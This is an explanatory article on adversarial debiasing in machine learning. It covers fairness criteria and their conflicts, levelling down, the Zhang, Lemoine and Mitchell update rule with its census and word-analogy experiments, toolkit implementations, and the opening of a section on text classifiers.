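# Adversarial debiasing as a general fairness method across tasks and datasets

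## What a general fairness method would have to do

Adversarial debiasing is a family of machine-learning methods for reducing the influence of a person's group, such as sex or race, on a model's predictions. Developers train two models together. The predictor does the main task, such as estimating whether an applicant will repay a loan. The adversary tries to guess the applicant's group from the predictor's output or some of its internal calculations. Training pushes the predictor to be accurate and to keep the adversary from guessing better than chance. The best-known version comes from *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), which includes a rule for updating the predictor when these two aims conflict.

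Adversarial debiasing does not depend on the predictor's task or the kind of data it uses, so researchers have offered it as a tool for almost any setting. In *End-To-End Bias Mitigation*, a survey that includes experiments, Feldman and Peake (2021) list among the method's benefits that it is "generalizable across datasets and applications". Whether that is true depends on what "fair" and "general" mean, and researchers use both words in several senses.

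### Why deleting the sensitive attribute fails

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into categories. It learns from past examples, each pairing an input X (in lending, what the lender knew about a person) with a true label Y (whether the person repaid). Usually the model computes a risk score, an estimate of the probability that Y is positive given X, and accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold. This decision is the prediction, Ŷ.

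Such a model can treat groups differently without anyone programming it to. One group may supply few training examples, so the model learns its patterns badly. The label may be a poor measure of what matters. For example, *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes systems for ranking patients that used past health-care costs to estimate illness. They underestimated the needs of minority patients, who had had less access to care. The groups may also differ in the outcome itself for historical reasons, in which case group membership helps the model predict it.

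In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) reject "fairness through unawareness", which means deleting the sensitive attribute A, here group membership, from the data. Their reason is that the data may contain redundant encodings, which are other inputs that reveal A. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives browsing history as an example. A visit to one website reveals very little about a person's gender, but hundreds of weak hints add up. Suppose two groups of equal size differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent, normally distributed features. One feature identifies a person's group 54 percent of the time, a hundred features together do so 84 percent of the time, and four hundred do so 98 percent of the time. The textbook also imagines a company that predicts income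 from DNA. Its model would work, to a degree, because DNA reveals ancestry and ancestry correlates with income in some countries, and removing a few genetic markers would not fix it.

Recent lending data show the same failure. Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, trained several models without the sensitive attributes on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. Under the simplest model, the disadvantaged subgroup's approval rate was 0.67 times that of the comparison group. Under a neural network, which was more accurate, the ratio fell to 0.58.

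A neural network can also encode the attribute A in its representation, Z. This is a list of numbers, computed between input and prediction, that condenses the input into a form useful for the task. The numbers are not labelled, so inspecting them does not show whether they encode sex or race. Researchers test for this with a probe. They freeze the network, train a new classifier to guess A from Z, and compare its accuracy with chance. Whatever a probe can still recover after debiasing is called leakage. A probe that beats chance on new people shows that Z carries information about A, but a probe at chance level may have been too weak to find it.

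### Four criteria and two hundred applicants

Most of the literature measures fairness with one of four criteria.

- Demographic parity: every group receives positive predictions at the same rate, so P(Ŷ=1 | A=a) is equal for all groups a.
- Equal opportunity: every group has the same true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=a), the share of qualified people whom the model accepts.
- Equalized odds: every group has the same true positive rate and also the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0, A=a), the share of unqualified people whom the model accepts.
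- Calibration by group: a given risk score means the same actual risk in every group. Among people with a score of 0.7, 70 percent turn out positive, whichever group they belong to.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A hundred blue and a hundred green applicants apply to a programme. Fifty of the blue applicants and 20 of the green are qualified, so the groups' base rates, meaning the shares who are qualified, are 50 and 20 percent. The table compares five ways of choosing applicants. Where a rule fixes the number of places, it accepts qualified applicants first.

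| Rule | Accepted (blue / green) | True positive rate (blue / green) | False positive rate (blue / green) | Errors (blue + green) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 50 / 20 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| 35 from each group | 35 / 35 | 70% / 100% | 0% / 19% | 15 + 15 |
| 20 from each group | 20 / 20 | 40% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 30 + 0 |
| 50 from each group | 50 / 50 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 38% | 0 + 30 |
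| Imperfect predictor with equal error rates | 45 / 24 | 80% / 80% | 10% / 10% | 15 + 12 |

The perfect predictor meets equalized odds but fails demographic parity, because it accepts half of the blue group and a fifth of the green group. Accepting 35 applicants from each group restores parity but causes 30 errors, since 15 qualified blue applicants are rejected and 15 unqualified green applicants are accepted. No other common number gives fewer errors, and any number from 20 to 50 gives the same total. This is an instance of a general lower bound on error under demographic parity.

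Hardt and colleagues based their case for equalized odds on this point, arguing that a criterion that forbids perfect prediction is a strange definition of non-discrimination. They add that parity does not guarantee decent treatment, since a firm could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still accept both at equal rates. Equalized odds, however, depends on the label. The example takes "qualified" as given, while in real data that label may come from past managers' ratings or arrest records, and equalized odds then passes on any injustice that shaped them. *Classification* includes this objection and adds that it applies equally to training a model on such a label at all.

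The criteria mostly cannot be satisfied together. Let p be a group's base rate. Under equalized odds, the group's acceptance rate equals FPR + p × (TPR − FPR), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates that all groups share. Two groups with different base rates can therefore have equal acceptance rates only if TPR equals FPR, in which case a qualified applicant has no better chance of acceptance than an unqualified one. Equalized odds also conflicts with calibration. In the last row of the table, 40 of the 45 accepted blue applicants are qualified (89 percent), against 16 of the 24 accepted green ones (67 percent), so the chance that an accepted applicant is qualified depends on the group.

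Adversarial debiasing faces this conflict too. Ordinary training tends to produce scores that are roughly calibrated in every group, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan find for income predictions on United States census data. But this happens only when the model can detect group membership from its inputs. Adversarial debiasing is meant to remove that ability, so a developer who succeeds should expect calibration to get worse.

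An experiment by Feldman and Peake shows that a method can do well on one fairness criterion and miss another. They trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute, and averaged the results of 100 runs. Adversarial debiasing cut the difference between the sexes in the rate of positive predictions from 19 percentage points to 2, while accuracy fell from 83.2 to 81.2 percent. The difference in true positive rates went from 29 points to just over 10 points in the opposite direction. The method therefore did very well on demographic parity but overshot on equal opportunity, slightly exceeding the 10-point tolerance that Feldman and Peake allowed.

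### Levelling down

Three of the table's rules satisfy demographic parity with 30 errors each, but they affect applicants very differently. Accepting 20 applicants from each group rejects 30 qualified blue applicants and benefits no green applicant. This is called levelling down, which means closing a gap between groups by making results worse for the better-served group.

Mittelstadt and colleagues object most strongly to making one group worse off when this does nothing for the other. They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has a lower true positive rate for Black patients. Its developers can flag more of the uncertain Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but adds some false alarms. At some point, further flags reduce accuracy too much. If the developers still want equal rates, they must move uncertain white patients from high risk to low risk, which causes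 the system to miss cancers without finding any others.

A fairness criterion requires some measure to be equal for two groups but doesn't set its value. Developers then pick the most accurate model that satisfies the criterion. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least where the model is unsure, and both groups include unsure cases. The most accurate way to reach equality therefore usually raises one group part of the way and lowers the other to meet it, even if no one intends that.

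How often fairness methods harm the better-served group without helping others seems to depend on the data. Earlier studies of image and text models found that these methods lowered results for the better-served groups with no gain for the rest. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods, including adversarial debiasing, on 44 tasks with tabular data (rows of records, as in a spreadsheet) and found that the disadvantaged group gained while the advantaged group lost. Depending on the method, the true positive rate rose by a large margin for the disadvantaged group in 22 to 88 percent of tasks and fell by a large margin for the advantaged group in 25 to 63 percent. Applying the strongest method only to the disadvantaged group kept the gains and avoided the losses, while the overall share of favourable decisions rose by only about 0.01. This option suits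 a lender, who can approve an extra loan, better than an employer with a fixed number of jobs.

Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. After a legal settlement, Meta introduced a system to even out which groups see its advertisements for opportunities such as housing. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), the system improved the metrics that the settlement prescribed, but it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the advertisements. Reporting only the gap between groups would have missed this, so the rates for each group matter as much as the gap.

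### Where adversarial debiasing intervenes

Developers can change the data before training, the training itself, or the outputs of a finished model. For example, they can change the data by giving more weight to records from an under-represented group. Hardt and colleagues adjust a finished model's outputs by taking any existing score and computing a separate acceptance threshold for each group, sometimes a randomized one, so that error rates match across groups. Their method requires no retraining, but the decision-maker must know each applicant's group and openly apply different thresholds.

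*BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standardised information sheets on bias-mitigation methods, classes adversarial debiasing as a training-stage method. The adversary needs A during training, but the finished predictor does not. The fairness criterion depends on the adversary's inputs. An adversary that receives only Ŷ pushes the predictor towards demographic parity. One that also receives the true label Y pushes it towards equalized odds, because the label already accounts for any legitimate difference between the groups.

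Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that methods at this stage can give the most accurate fair model but are less general, since they usually suit particular kinds of model and require access to the training process. This view and Feldman and Peake's praise can both be right. Adversarial debiasing does not depend on the subject matter, but its standard form needs a predictor that learns by small adjustments to its weights, as neural networks do. It therefore does not fit decision trees or a purchased model that the buyer cannot retrain. Particular implementations can be narrower still, and the version in AIF360, IBM's widely used fairness toolkit, handles only yes-or-no predictions on tabular data.

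The phrase "adversarial debiasing framework" covers many of these versions and does not appear to be the name of any single method. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell called their proposal a framework, and later researchers have used the word for designs that differ in what the adversary sees and how training proceeds. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (2021) uses the abbreviation ADF for a different thing, a tool that generates test cases to expose discrimination but does not itself remove bias.

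### Four meanings of "general"

In the most modest sense, a general method is a training recipe that developers rerun for every new task and type of data. According to the guide to Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, part of another open-source toolkit, the recipe needs only inputs X, labels Y, sensitive attributes A and two neural networks, and it covers both classification and the prediction of quantities. Evidence for this kind of generality comes from running the recipe on many tasks and comparing it with rival methods. The drawback is repeated training, which *Towards Universal Debiasing for Language Models-based Tabular Data Generation* (2025) describes for methods that generate debiased tables: a guarantee about gender in predictions of income does not extend to predictions of education, and a table with several outcomes and several sensitive attributes needs a new round of training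 for each pair of outcome and attribute.

A reusable representation would remove that burden, because developers could debias Z once and let others build any classifier on top of it. If Z is fully independent of A, then so is anything computed from Z alone, which guarantees demographic parity. The guarantee fails if Z retains any information about A. Equalized odds has no similar guarantee across tasks, because a representation that is independent of A among people with the same credit outcome may still reveal A among people with the same medical diagnosis. A test of reusability therefore needs labels that played no part in the debiasing.

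Hospitals and banks often want a single finished model that stays fair and accurate on people unlike those in its training data. In *An adversarial training framework for mitigating algorithmic biases in clinical machine learning*, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict COVID-19 status against an adversary that tried to predict either the patient's ethnicity or the hospital. Using the hospital makes sense if the model should ignore differences between sites. Only results from a site that contributed no training data can show whether such a model stays fair and accurate at a new hospital.

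In the most demanding sense, a general method would work without group labels. *MABR* (2024) argues for this because developers may not know in advance which biases a dataset contains, privacy rules and ethical concerns make the labels hard to collect, and one body of text may hold several biases at once. Its adversarial method for text trains auxiliary classifiers to detect bias without specifying the biases in advance. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (Leteno and colleagues, 2025) sets a weaker requirement. It does without sensitive attributes only in the dataset being debiased, and uses domain adaptation to carry over what a model learned from other data. Both approaches still need group labels in a test set to compare true positive rates between groups.

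## Income prediction and word analogies: the method of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell

The toolkits Fairlearn and AIF360 both implement the version of adversarial debiasing in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell built it largely from existing parts, and one of the most important came from work unrelated to fairness.

### Gradient reversal and censored representations

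A neural network learns by gradient descent. Its loss measures how wrong its current predictions are. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight in the network, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. At every training step, the computer estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples by passing an error signal backwards through the network, from each layer to the one before. It then moves all the weights a short way in the direction opposite to the gradient.

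Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, altered that signal for domain adaptation, where a model learns from one kind of data and must then work on another. For instance, a model might learn to tell good film reviews from bad ones and then have to do the same for unlabelled book reviews. Their network has a feature extractor that turns each input into a representation Z, a label predictor that estimates Y from Z, and a domain classifier that predicts from Z whether the review is about a film or a book. A gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014), sits between Z and the domain classifier. It passes numbers forward unchanged but multiplies the error signal by a negative number, −λ, on the way back. The domain classifier therefore learns to tell film reviews from book reviews, while the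 feature extractor learns to make their representations alike.

Each training step changes the extractor's weights by −μ(∇L_Y − λ∇L_D), where μ is the step size, ∇L_Y is the gradient of the label predictor's loss and ∇L_D is the gradient of the domain classifier's loss. Ordinary training on two tasks at once would add λ∇L_D instead of subtracting it. Ganin and colleagues tested the method on product reviews, image recognition and matching photographs of the same pedestrian. They argued that it suits almost any feed-forward network, in which information flows only from input to output.

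Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, put a sensitive attribute in the place of the domain. They credited Ganin's group with the inspiration and traced adversarial learning back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1991. Their system trains four networks. An encoder computes Z from X, a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z, a predictor estimates Y from Z, and an adversary guesses A from Z. The encoder, decoder and predictor together minimise

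L = w₁C + w₂D + w₃E,

where C is the error in rebuilding X, D measures how well the adversary does, and E is the error in predicting Y. The adversary meanwhile maximises D. The term C is there for the sake of reuse, since a representation that keeps most of X may serve later tasks that nobody had in mind. A developer with only one task can set w₁ to zero.

Edwards and Storkey also showed why a defeated adversary should protect people from later classifiers. For any classifier built on Z, the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions cannot exceed the largest gap that any classifier of the same family could produce. A well-trained adversary from that family estimates this largest gap. If the best adversary cannot tell the groups apart, no classifier in its family can give them different rates of positive predictions. This protection covers only that family, so a more flexible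 classifier might find a difference that the adversary missed.

Edwards and Storkey tested the method on the Adult dataset, 45,222 census records with sex as the sensitive attribute, and on about 100,000 American hospital records, where the models predicted readmission and the sensitive attribute was race. They compared it with an earlier method that sorts people into clusters meant to reveal little about their group. They scored every model by its accuracy minus t times the gap in positive predictions between groups, for values of t from 0 to 3. The adversarial models scored higher at every t on both datasets, and the difference was statistically significant over most of the range. Giving D more weight relative to E narrowed the gap between the sexes only up to a point.

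Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, studied the case where developers know the sensitive attribute of only a few people. Their adversary also reads Z and relies on gradient reversal, but it learns from a separate, smaller set of records. The choice of these records determines the fairness criterion. If they include people with both outcomes, Z has to lose all information about A, which leads to demographic parity, but if they include only people whose true label is positive, Z has to lose it only within that group, which leads to equal opportunity.

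The results on Adult followed this pattern. Training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise the treatment of high earners, and training it on low earners did most for low earners. Training it on as few as 500 records, 1.5 percent of the training data, had a marked effect in most cases. Using equal numbers of men and women in the adversary's data made the results fairer and more consistent from run to run, but reduced accuracy more than unbalanced data did.

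### Moving the adversary to the output

All these adversaries take the representation Z as input, whereas Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell gave theirs the prediction Ŷ. Removing information about A from Z protects every later use of the representation. If only Ŷ is free of that information, the network's inner layers may still fully encode sex or race, and a second classifier built on those layers can use it. Beutel and colleagues thought that independence inside the network was probably the stronger condition, which is good for fairness but may reduce accuracy.

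An adversary is easier to use on the output. For a yes-or-no task, Ŷ is a single number, whereas Z may hold hundreds, so an output adversary has far less to search and can be very small. It also works for logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and has no inner layer for an adversary to read. An adversary on Z needs more power. The theory behind Ganin and colleagues' method requires the domain classifier to be at least as flexible as the label predictor. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022), a follow-up to Edwards and Storkey's work, reached a similar conclusion from experiments. It warns that a strong adversary may still recover information that a weak one missed, and suggests training against several adversaries of increasing strength.

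### The update rule

Let W be the predictor's weights and U the adversary's. The predictor has a loss L_P, which measures its errors on the task, and the adversary has a loss L_A, which measures its errors in guessing A. At each step the adversary takes an ordinary gradient step to lower L_A. The predictor's weights move in the direction opposite to

∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A,

where all gradients are with respect to W and proj(∇L_P) is the projection of ∇L_P on ∇L_A. If g stands for ∇L_P and h for ∇L_A, the projection is ((g·h)/(h·h)) h, the part of g that points along h. Zhang and colleagues define it as zero when h is zero.

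A hypothetical predictor with two weights shows what each term does. Suppose that ∇L_P = (3, 1) and ∇L_A = (1, 0). Increasing the first weight would raise both losses, so decreasing it would lower both. Projecting (3, 1) on (1, 0) gives (3, 0), and subtracting this projection from ∇L_P leaves (0, 1). Subtracting α∇L_A, with α = 1, then gives (−1, 1). The predictor's weights move in the opposite direction, (1, −1).

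The table compares this with simpler rules. For a short step, the change in a loss is the dot product of its gradient with the step, and the table gives the change per unit of step size.

| Rule | Direction that the predictor subtracts | Change in L_P | Change in L_A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | (3, 1) | −10 | −3 |
| Gradient reversal, λ = 1 | (2, 1) | −7 | −2 |
| Projection only, α = 0 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 |
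| Full rule, α = 0.2 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.4 | +0.2 |
| Full rule, α = 1 | (−1, 1) | +2 | +1 |

Ordinary training lowers the predictor's loss fastest, but it also lowers the adversary's loss, because the quickest way to improve the prediction here is to use the sensitive attribute. Gradient reversal with λ = 1 slows this without stopping it. Raising the adversary's loss would take a λ above 3, and the right value changes from batch to batch. The projection removes the part of the predictor's gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient, whatever its size, so the step no longer helps the adversary. Zhang and colleagues added the last term because without it nothing in the update would push the adversary's loss up, and the randomness of training on small batches would probably end up helping the adversary.

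The full rule can also be read as gradient reversal with a self-adjusting strength λ. It equals ∇L_P − λ∇L_A, where λ = α + (g·h)/(h·h), which is 3 + α in the example. For any short step, the adversary's loss then rises by α times the squared length of h, per unit of step size. In the example, the predictor's own loss falls only if α is below one third, so it rises when α = 1.

The projection also has a drawback when the two aims agree. If ∇L_P were (−3, 1), an ordinary step would improve the prediction and raise the adversary's loss by 3. The full rule with α = 1 removes that useful component, and the adversary's loss rises by only 1. The projection removes the component along the adversary's gradient whether it would help or harm the adversary, although it only needs to be removed when it would help.

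### What the adversary receives

Zhang and colleagues gave the adversary Ŷ alone for demographic parity, and both Ŷ and Y for equalized odds. For equal opportunity, they used Beutel's method of training the adversary only on people with the relevant true label. In each case the adversary has to receive the predictor's continuous score, because a decision that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no usable gradient.

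Giving the adversary the true label lowers its loss by a fixed amount that the predictor cannot change. In the Adult test set, one person in three is a woman. An adversary given only this proportion has an average loss of 0.636 (using natural logarithms). Only 15 percent of people who earn more than $50,000 are women, so an adversary that also receives each person's true income band has a loss of 0.612. Under equalized odds, the predictor must keep Ŷ from lowering the loss below 0.612.

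For yes-or-no tasks Zhang and colleagues designed a small adversary that first computes

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(Ŷ)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, σ⁻¹ is its inverse, and c is a number the adversary learns. The adversary then guesses A from a weighted sum of s, sY and s(1 − Y). With c = 0, s is just the score. As c grows, scores above one half move towards 1 and scores below it towards 0. If 1 + |c| is 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The adversary can thus act almost as if it saw the final decision, while gradients still flow through it.

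### Three propositions and their conditions

The paper's first proposition is that, if both models converge, the adversary ends up with the same loss it would have had by ignoring Ŷ. This holds if the adversary's loss is convex in its own weights and concave in the predictor's, some setting of the predictor's weights gives everyone the same score, and the adversary can ignore Ŷ. Because the adversary has converged, its loss is no higher than if it ignored Ŷ. Because the predictor has converged, it cannot raise the adversary's loss by switching to the constant score, which would make Ŷ useless to the adversary. The adversary's loss is therefore also no lower than if it ignored Ŷ, so the two losses are equal.

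The other two propositions connect this result to fairness. The second assumes that the sensitive attribute A is discrete and that the adversary receives only Ŷ and predicts A from it as well as possible. If the adversary's loss is still no lower than H(A), the entropy of A, then Ŷ must be independent of A, which is demographic parity. H(A) is the loss from predicting A using only the frequency of each group, so any dependence would have let the adversary do better. By the same argument, the third proposition establishes equalized odds when the adversary also receives Y and its loss is no lower than H(A | Y). Both propositions extend to continuous variables. They also extend to weaker adversaries, with weaker conclusions. For example, a linear adversary can guarantee only that no linear relationship remains.

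Most neural networks violate these conditions because their losses are neither convex nor concave. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this in a footnote and said that proofs of this kind need some such assumption. They also wrote that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory and in practice.

The update rule suggests one reason. Its first two terms together are always at right angles to ∇L_A, so the third term cannot cancel them, and the sum is zero only when ∇L_A is zero. This helps the proof because the predictor cannot converge while the adversary still has something to gain. But when ∇L_A is zero, the projection is zero too, leaving only ∇L_P. A fair model can usually still reduce its errors by becoming slightly unfair, so its ∇L_P is not zero and the rule pushes it away from the fair solution. With a fixed step size, training will tend to hover around that solution instead of stopping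 there.

*Adversarial Debiasing*, a guide from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists as a limitation that the technique gives no formal guarantee of eliminating bias. The propositions do not really contradict this, because they describe what holds if training succeeds completely, so a developer still has to measure the finished model.

### An artificial example and the word analogies

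Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell began with artificial data for which they knew the right answer. Each person belongs at random to group 0 or group 1, written r, and has a hidden quality v that averages 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. The model receives r and a noisy measurement u of v, and must predict whether a second noisy measurement of v is above zero. Without debiasing, logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), so belonging to group 1 directly raised the score. With an adversary for demographic parity, it learned σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6).

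The measurement u is on average one unit higher in group 1. The negative weight on r cancels this difference exactly, so the score has the same distribution in both groups. However, two people from different groups with the same measurement get different scores. For u = 1, the original model gives 0.67 to a member of group 0 and 0.80 to a member of group 1, while the debiased model gives 0.77 and 0.65. Without r, the model could not have reached parity while still using u.

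The next test used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, or vector, so that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. People often use them to complete analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to ...". To find the missing word, a program adds the vectors for "woman" and "he", subtracts the one for "man" and looks for the word whose vector is nearest the result. Embeddings learned from ordinary text also reproduce stereotypes when used to complete analogies.

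Following Bolukbasi and others, Zhang and colleagues computed a gender direction from the differences between ten pairs of male and female words. For each analogy in a standard Google collection, the sensitive attribute was the position of the correct fourth word along this direction. The label was a whole vector, so both it and the attribute were continuous. The predictor computed the usual analogy vector v and then removed part of it, giving Ŷ = v − w(w·v), where the vector w was the only learned parameter. The adversary was a linear function of Ŷ.

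Without the adversary, w was nearly perpendicular to the gender direction (a dot product of 0.08). With it, the dot product was 0.55 and w had a length of 0.96, so the model removed some gender content. Before debiasing, the nearest words for "he is to she as doctor is to ..." were nurse, nanny, fiancée and maid. Afterwards, they were nurse, obstetrician, pediatrician and dentist. Nurse stayed first because it is the nearest neighbour of doctor in these embeddings, so no debiasing of this kind could move it from first place. The model still completed the analogy "man is to woman as he is to she".

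This evidence is encouraging but thin, because the paper shows completions for only one analogy and gives no count of how many stereotyped analogies disappeared or how many correct ones survived. The model also removed only part of the gender component. If the gender direction has length one, a vector pointing along it keeps about 70 percent of its length in that direction after processing.

### The census test, person by person

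The main experiment used the Adult dataset and a logistic regression predictor, whose inputs included sex itself and categories such as "husband" and "wife". The adversary was trained to enforce equalized odds. Overall accuracy on the 16,281 people in the test set fell from 86.0 to 84.5 percent, and the error rates for men and women became almost equal. The paper reports the full counts, which can be used to see who gained and who lost.

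| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High earners the model missed | 265 of 590 (44.9%) | 263 of 590 (44.6%) | 1,194 of 3,256 (36.7%) | 1,416 of 3,256 (43.5%) |
| Low earners it took for high earners | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 313 of 4,831 (6.5%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 533 of 7,604 (7.0%) |
| Share of the group predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
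| Share of those predictions that were right | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 92.9% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 82.1% |

Before debiasing, the model missed high-earning women 8.2 percentage points more often than high-earning men. Debiasing reduced the gap to 1.1 points, but about 95 percent of the reduction came from missing more high-earning men, which is a form of levelling down. The debiased model missed 222 more of these men than the original and found two more high-earning women.

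The model now wrongly predicted a high income for 193 more low-earning women and 164 fewer low-earning men. Whether this helps the women depends on how the prediction is used. If a prediction of high income led to a loan offer, some of them would gain access to credit and some would get loans they could not repay.

The debiased model was also worse than the original at telling high-earning women from low-earning ones, which the equal error rates don't show. It predicted a high income for 195 more women than the original did, but correctly identified only two more high earners. Lowering the original model's threshold for women to accept the next 195 in its ranking would almost certainly have found many more.

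Equalized odds explains why, because it requires the same false positive and false negative rates for both sexes. The original model separated high earners from low earners better among women than among men, finding 55 percent of the high-earning women with very few false alarms. Error rates that good were not achievable for men, so the predictions for women had to get worse to match. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points for women and 0.5 points for men. Positive predictions also came to mean different things for the two sexes, since they were right for about half of the women and more than three quarters of the men, which shows the conflict between equalized odds and calibration in real data.

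Zhang and colleagues found that neither of the remaining differences was statistically significant (p = 0.25 for low earners and 0.62 for high earners). But the test set has only 590 high-earning women, so the test for high earners has little power. The 95 percent interval around the 1.1-point gap runs from about −3 to +5 points. The counts also come from one model trained on one split of the data, whereas Beutel and colleagues averaged ten runs of each of their models.

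Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell report smaller differences in error rates between the sexes than Beutel's model showed, though they acknowledge that Beutel's model missed fewer high earners. Even without debiasing, the two predictors were very different, as Beutel's missed 7 percent of high-earning women and 18 percent of high-earning men, while the new one missed 45 and 37 percent. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the adversary from that of the underlying model.

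### Keeping the training stable

In the first attempts at the census experiment, training got stuck in poor solutions, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by setting α = √t, where t is the number of steps taken so far, and shrinking the step size η in proportion to 1/t. The predictor therefore mostly learns the task early in training, and the adversary influences it more later. The product αη, which determines how far the adversary's term moves the weights, still shrinks towards zero, in proportion to 1/√t. Without the falling step size, the growing α would have made training diverge.

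Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell described adversarial training as "hard to get right and often touchy", because badly chosen settings quickly made the algorithm diverge. Edwards and Storkey had run into the same trouble three years earlier. They explained that the encoder's gradients are too weak to learn from if the adversary is too good, and uninformative if it is too poor. They tried pausing the adversary's updates when it guessed the attribute correctly more than 90 percent of the time, and the encoder's when that figure fell below 60 percent, which sometimes helped.

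Fairlearn's guide shows how much this matters to an ordinary user. It first trains a network on Adult for demographic parity with simple settings. The resulting model predicts an income above $50,000 for 2 percent of women and 52 percent of men. The gap of 49 points is more than twice the gap in the data, where 11 percent of women and 30 percent of men earn that much.

The guide then applies the growing α, a falling step size and regular checks during training. This reduced the gap to 12.7 points, with an accuracy of 80 percent, only a little above the 76 percent that a model would get by predicting a low income for everyone. The gap also reversed direction, with the tuned model predicting a high income for 26 percent of women and 13 percent of men. Training was set to stop early if the gap fell below 3 points while accuracy stayed above 80 percent, but the final result was well short of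 that. The guide warns of mode collapse, in which the predictor gives nearly everyone the same answer, and reports that networks with one hidden layer were the easiest to train on this dataset.

### How general the method was, on paper and in software

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell listed generality among the method's distinguishing properties. It can pursue any of three fairness criteria, it applies unchanged when the label or the sensitive attribute is continuous, and it works with a predictor of any complexity as long as the predictor is trained with gradients. The update rule is consistent with this, but all three of their experiments used very simple predictors, namely logistic regression and a linear adjustment of word vectors. The artificial example and the census test cover discrete attributes, and the analogies cover continuous ones. They did not try the method on a deep network, where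 the claim about predictor complexity matters most.

The toolkits had to turn the recipe into working code, and each kept a different part of it.

| | The 2018 proposal | AIF360, main version | Fairlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Classification and regression | Yes-or-no classification | Classification and regression |
| Sensitive attribute | Discrete or continuous | Two groups | Binary, categorical or continuous |
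| Predictor | Any model trained by gradients | A built-in network with one hidden layer | A neural network of the user's choice |
| Adversary's inputs | Ŷ, with or without Y | Ŷ and Y | Ŷ, with or without Y |
| Strength α | √t | Fixed, 0.1 by default | The user's choice |

AIF360 fixes α at 0.1 and leaves out the schedule that the original experiment needed. A second version in the same toolkit, with a scikit-learn-style interface, offers the schedule as an option and can treat combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, as separate groups, but α still defaults to 0.1. A study that runs AIF360 with its default settings therefore tests a weaker procedure than the one Zhang and colleagues published.

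An early release of AIF360 also computes the projection separately for each block of weights in the network, whereas the paper's formula uses the whole gradient at once. A step still cannot help the adversary, but it makes less progress on the predictor's task. One block is a single number, the offset that shifts all scores up or down. Subtracting the projection of one number onto another leaves zero, so the task's gradient never changes this offset directly and only the adversary's term does.

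Even the fairness criterion is easy to mistake. The AIF360 entry in *BiMi Sheets* describes the method as working towards demographic parity, and AIF360's own description mentions only hiding the group from an adversary that reads the predictions. But the adversary in the early code also receives the true labels, in the same form as in the census experiment, which makes equalized odds the target. A lender that wanted equal approval rates and relied on these descriptions could pursue equalized odds instead without noticing.

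Fairlearn comes much closer to the original claim. It automatically chooses the loss, which the 2018 paper had left open, using cross-entropy (the standard penalty for misjudged probabilities) for categories and squared error for quantities. It accepts any network written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two common programming libraries for neural networks. However, the input must be a numeric matrix with one row per person, so users must first convert text or photographs into that form.

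Zhang and colleagues left open several questions about how general their method is. They did not know whether a more complex predictor needs a more complex adversary, particularly when the variables are continuous, or whether several adversaries together could remove racial bias from image recognition. They also asked whether their debiased word embeddings would still be useful for tasks harder than analogies.

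## Tweets and biographies: text classifiers that still reveal the author's group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell tested their method on census data and word vectors. Ordinary text is harder to debias because a tweet's spelling, slang, topic and grammar all hint at its author's race or age, even when neither is stated, and a classifier needs the same words to make its predictions. Deep networks turn the words into a representation Z, and researchers who apply adversarial debiasing to text usually train the adversary on Z instead of the final prediction.

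### What a fresh probe recovered

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, had decisions about credit, insurance and hiring in mind, but they knew of no public text dataset for such decisions that also recorded the writers' demographic groups. They used tweets instead. One task was to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative. They labeled each tweet by its emojis, then deleted the emojis from the text. The other task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user, after they had deleted the mention. Neither task has an obvious link to race, gender or age.

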